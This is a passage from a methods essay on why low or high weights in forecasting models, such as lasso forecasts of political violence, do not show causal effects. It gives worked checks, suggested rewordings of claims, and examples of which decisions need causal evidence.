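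These choices affect what readers do. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* (Vera-Ponce and Ballena-Caicedo, 2026) notes that a policymaker who reads that low education is a risk factor for poor blood sugar control may conclude that more education would improve it. But the association could reflect income or access to care. Careful wording in the results is not enough if the discussion recommends changing a predictor, as 19 of the tuberculosis studies did.

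Forecasting an outcome and estimating causal effects usually require separate models, even when the data are the same. Arnold and colleagues illustrate this with cancer patients, who are at risk of dangerous blood clots. To predict who would get a clot, an earlier study selected two of 20 candidate predictors: the site of the tumour and the level of D-dimer, a protein that appears in the blood once clotting has begun. D-dimer predicts clots well because it is a sign of clotting, but it does not cause clots.

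To estimate how much chemotherapy raises the risk of a clot, Arnold and colleagues would instead adjust for age, sex, and the site and size of the tumour. They would leave out the platelet count because chemotherapy changes it, and that change may be one way chemotherapy affects clotting. The prediction model can't estimate this effect because it doesn't include chemotherapy.

Researchers should also score related covariates as a group. Bank Underground's *Explainability in machine learning* (2026) notes that common importance scores implicitly assume that the inputs are independent, which they rarely are. In the earlier invented example with two closely correlated covariates, $X_1$ and $X_2$, removing either one and refitting raised the squared error by 0.05. Removing both would raise it by 0.95, about six times as much as removing the unrelated covariate $X_3$ (0.16). A reader who saw only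 the separate scores would think that $X_3$ mattered most. Researchers should choose the groups before seeing any scores. Otherwise, they could keep combining covariates until a favoured group scored highest.

Arnold and colleagues go further and advise against ranking predictors in nearly all cases, because the size and even the sign of each weight depend on the other covariates in the model. Their advice seems too strict for forecasters, who need to know which data are worth collecting.

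### Four checks on a low weight

Suppose a study of 100 countries behaves like the worked system. The researchers forecast violence one month ahead using a lasso with a penalty of 0.15. The weights, measured per standard deviation of each covariate, are 1.18 for current violence and 0.01 for poverty. The table shows how poverty's weight changes when the researchers change the model but keep the same penalty.

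| Version of the model | Weight on poverty | Fall in squared error from including poverty |
|---|---|---|
| One month ahead | 0.01 | 0.5% |
| One month ahead, without current violence | 0.85 | 49% |
| Twelve months ahead | 0.63 | 21% |
| One month ahead, with a constant for each country | Cannot be estimated | None |

The researchers should refit the model without lagged outcomes. Doing so raises the weight on poverty from 0.01 to 0.85, so the low weight came from including current violence. The refit can't show whether poverty caused that violence or whether something that accompanies poverty, such as weak institutions, did. If the weight had stayed near zero, the lagged outcome would not have been the reason for it. The researchers should also remove covariates that closely follow past violence, such as the number of displaced people, because these could hide poverty's contribution in the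 same way.

**Refitting at several horizons** shows how a factor's weight changes with the forecast period. If the weight rises with the horizon, as it does here, the one-month result is a poor guide to longer periods. A slow-acting cause would produce this pattern, but so would a lasting proxy such as night-time light. A weight that rises and then falls suggests a temporary influence, like the drought in the earlier example. If the weight stays low throughout, the factor may not matter, or its effect may take longer to appear than the longest horizon. The researchers need to fit the model separately for each horizon and should evaluate every fit on the same months, so that a few unusually violent months don't affect only some of the results.

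**Reports should compare results from pooled data with results from changes within each country.** In the worked system, poverty does not vary within a country, so its weight cannot be estimated once the model includes a constant for each country. The results table should say "cannot be estimated", because readers could mistake a zero for a finding. If a factor has a clear weight in the pooled model but none within countries where it does vary, it probably helps to identify which countries are violent but not when violence will rise. It might also stand in for some other lasting difference between countries. A low weight in both versions is more informative, if the factor varied enough for the model to detect a relationship.

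The researchers should draw many new samples from the data, refit the model on each one, and count how often it selects poverty. They should draw whole countries instead of single months, because months from the same country are so alike. Suppose the model selects poverty in 60 of 100 resamples and infant mortality in the other 40. A low weight on poverty in any one fit then depends mostly on which countries were drawn, and the researchers should report the two variables as a group.

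If the model drops poverty in all 100 resamples, the result is stable, but poverty could still be an important cause, as it is in the worked system.

### Rewriting a claim about poverty

Suppose that the researchers had run only the one-month model and written:

> Poverty does not drive violence, since its weight in our model is close to zero.

The weight can't support this sentence, because the model estimated how much poverty improves a forecast, not what would happen if poverty changed. The sentence also leaves out the horizon and the fact that the model included current violence. After the checks, the researchers could write instead:

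> In 100 countries, adding poverty to forecasts of violence that already used current violence lowered the squared error by only 0.5% one month ahead (weight 0.01), but by 21% twelve months ahead. We did not estimate how reducing poverty would affect violence.

If they had fitted only the one-month model, they should leave out the twelve-month result and state that they didn't test longer horizons.

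It would be just as wrong to cite the rise in poverty's weight to 0.63 as evidence that poverty drives violence in the long run. Iacus and colleagues make the same mistake when they call climate a "driver".

### What can users do with the results?

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two decisions about rain. In one, a policymaker facing a drought has to decide whether to pay for a rain dance, which is worthwhile only if it causes rain. In the other, a policymaker who sees clouds has to decide whether to take an umbrella, which is useful whenever rain is likely enough, whatever causes it.

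The difference can be written as a derivative. Let *a* be the action, *Y* the rain and π(*a*, *Y*) the payoff. Then

$$\frac{d\pi}{da} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial a} + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{dY}{da}$$

An umbrella doesn't affect the rain, so *dY/da* is zero and only the first term remains. The size of that term depends on how much it rains, which a forecast can predict. The benefit of a rain dance comes entirely from the second term, which depends on the causal effect *dY/da*.

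An agency sending food to districts where the harvest is likely to fail needs to know where people will run short. A good forecast can provide this without identifying what would have prevented the shortage. Choosing how to prevent the next crisis, for example by building irrigation or negotiating a ceasefire, requires estimates of causal effects, which the forecasting model does not provide.

| Result | What users can do with it | What would need causal evidence |
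|---|---|---|
| A district has a high forecast risk | Send staff and supplies early | Choosing a policy to prevent the crisis |
| A covariate has a high weight | Measure it more often or more accurately | Trying to change it to reduce the risk |
| A covariate has a low weight at one month | Consider leaving it out of one-month forecasts | Cancelling a programme that targets it |
| A covariate's weight rises with the horizon | Use it in long-range forecasts | Expecting a programme that targets it to work eventually |

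Even the decision to carry an umbrella depends on knowing that umbrellas keep people dry, which is causal knowledge. Kleinberg and colleagues' main example was hip and knee replacement, which does little good for patients who die soon afterwards. They proposed using predicted mortality to redirect operations to patients likely to live longer.

Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, object that this assumes all patients with the same risk of death would benefit equally. They also note that the forecasts would often be wrong. By Kleinberg and colleagues' own figures, replacing the riskiest 10% of patients would avoid 10,512 futile operations but postpone surgery for 38,533 people who would not have died, nearly four for every futile operation avoided.

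The same problem can arise with food aid. Suppose two districts are the same size, and 80% of households in the first will run short of food, compared with 40% in the second. Fighting has closed most roads to the first district, so a shipment would reach only 5% of its households, compared with 20% in the second. Sending the shipment to the first district would help a quarter as many people. The agency therefore needs to know how much the aid would help in each district, as well as the forecast.

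An agency could also ask for two forecasts for each district, one with aid and one without. Ramspek and colleagues call this counterfactual prediction and note that it requires causal methods, because each district's history shows only one of the two outcomes. An ordinary forecasting model is trained on data from periods when agencies often sent aid to the places most at risk, so its forecasts already reflect the effects of the usual aid. A district may look safe only because aid has always arrived in time.
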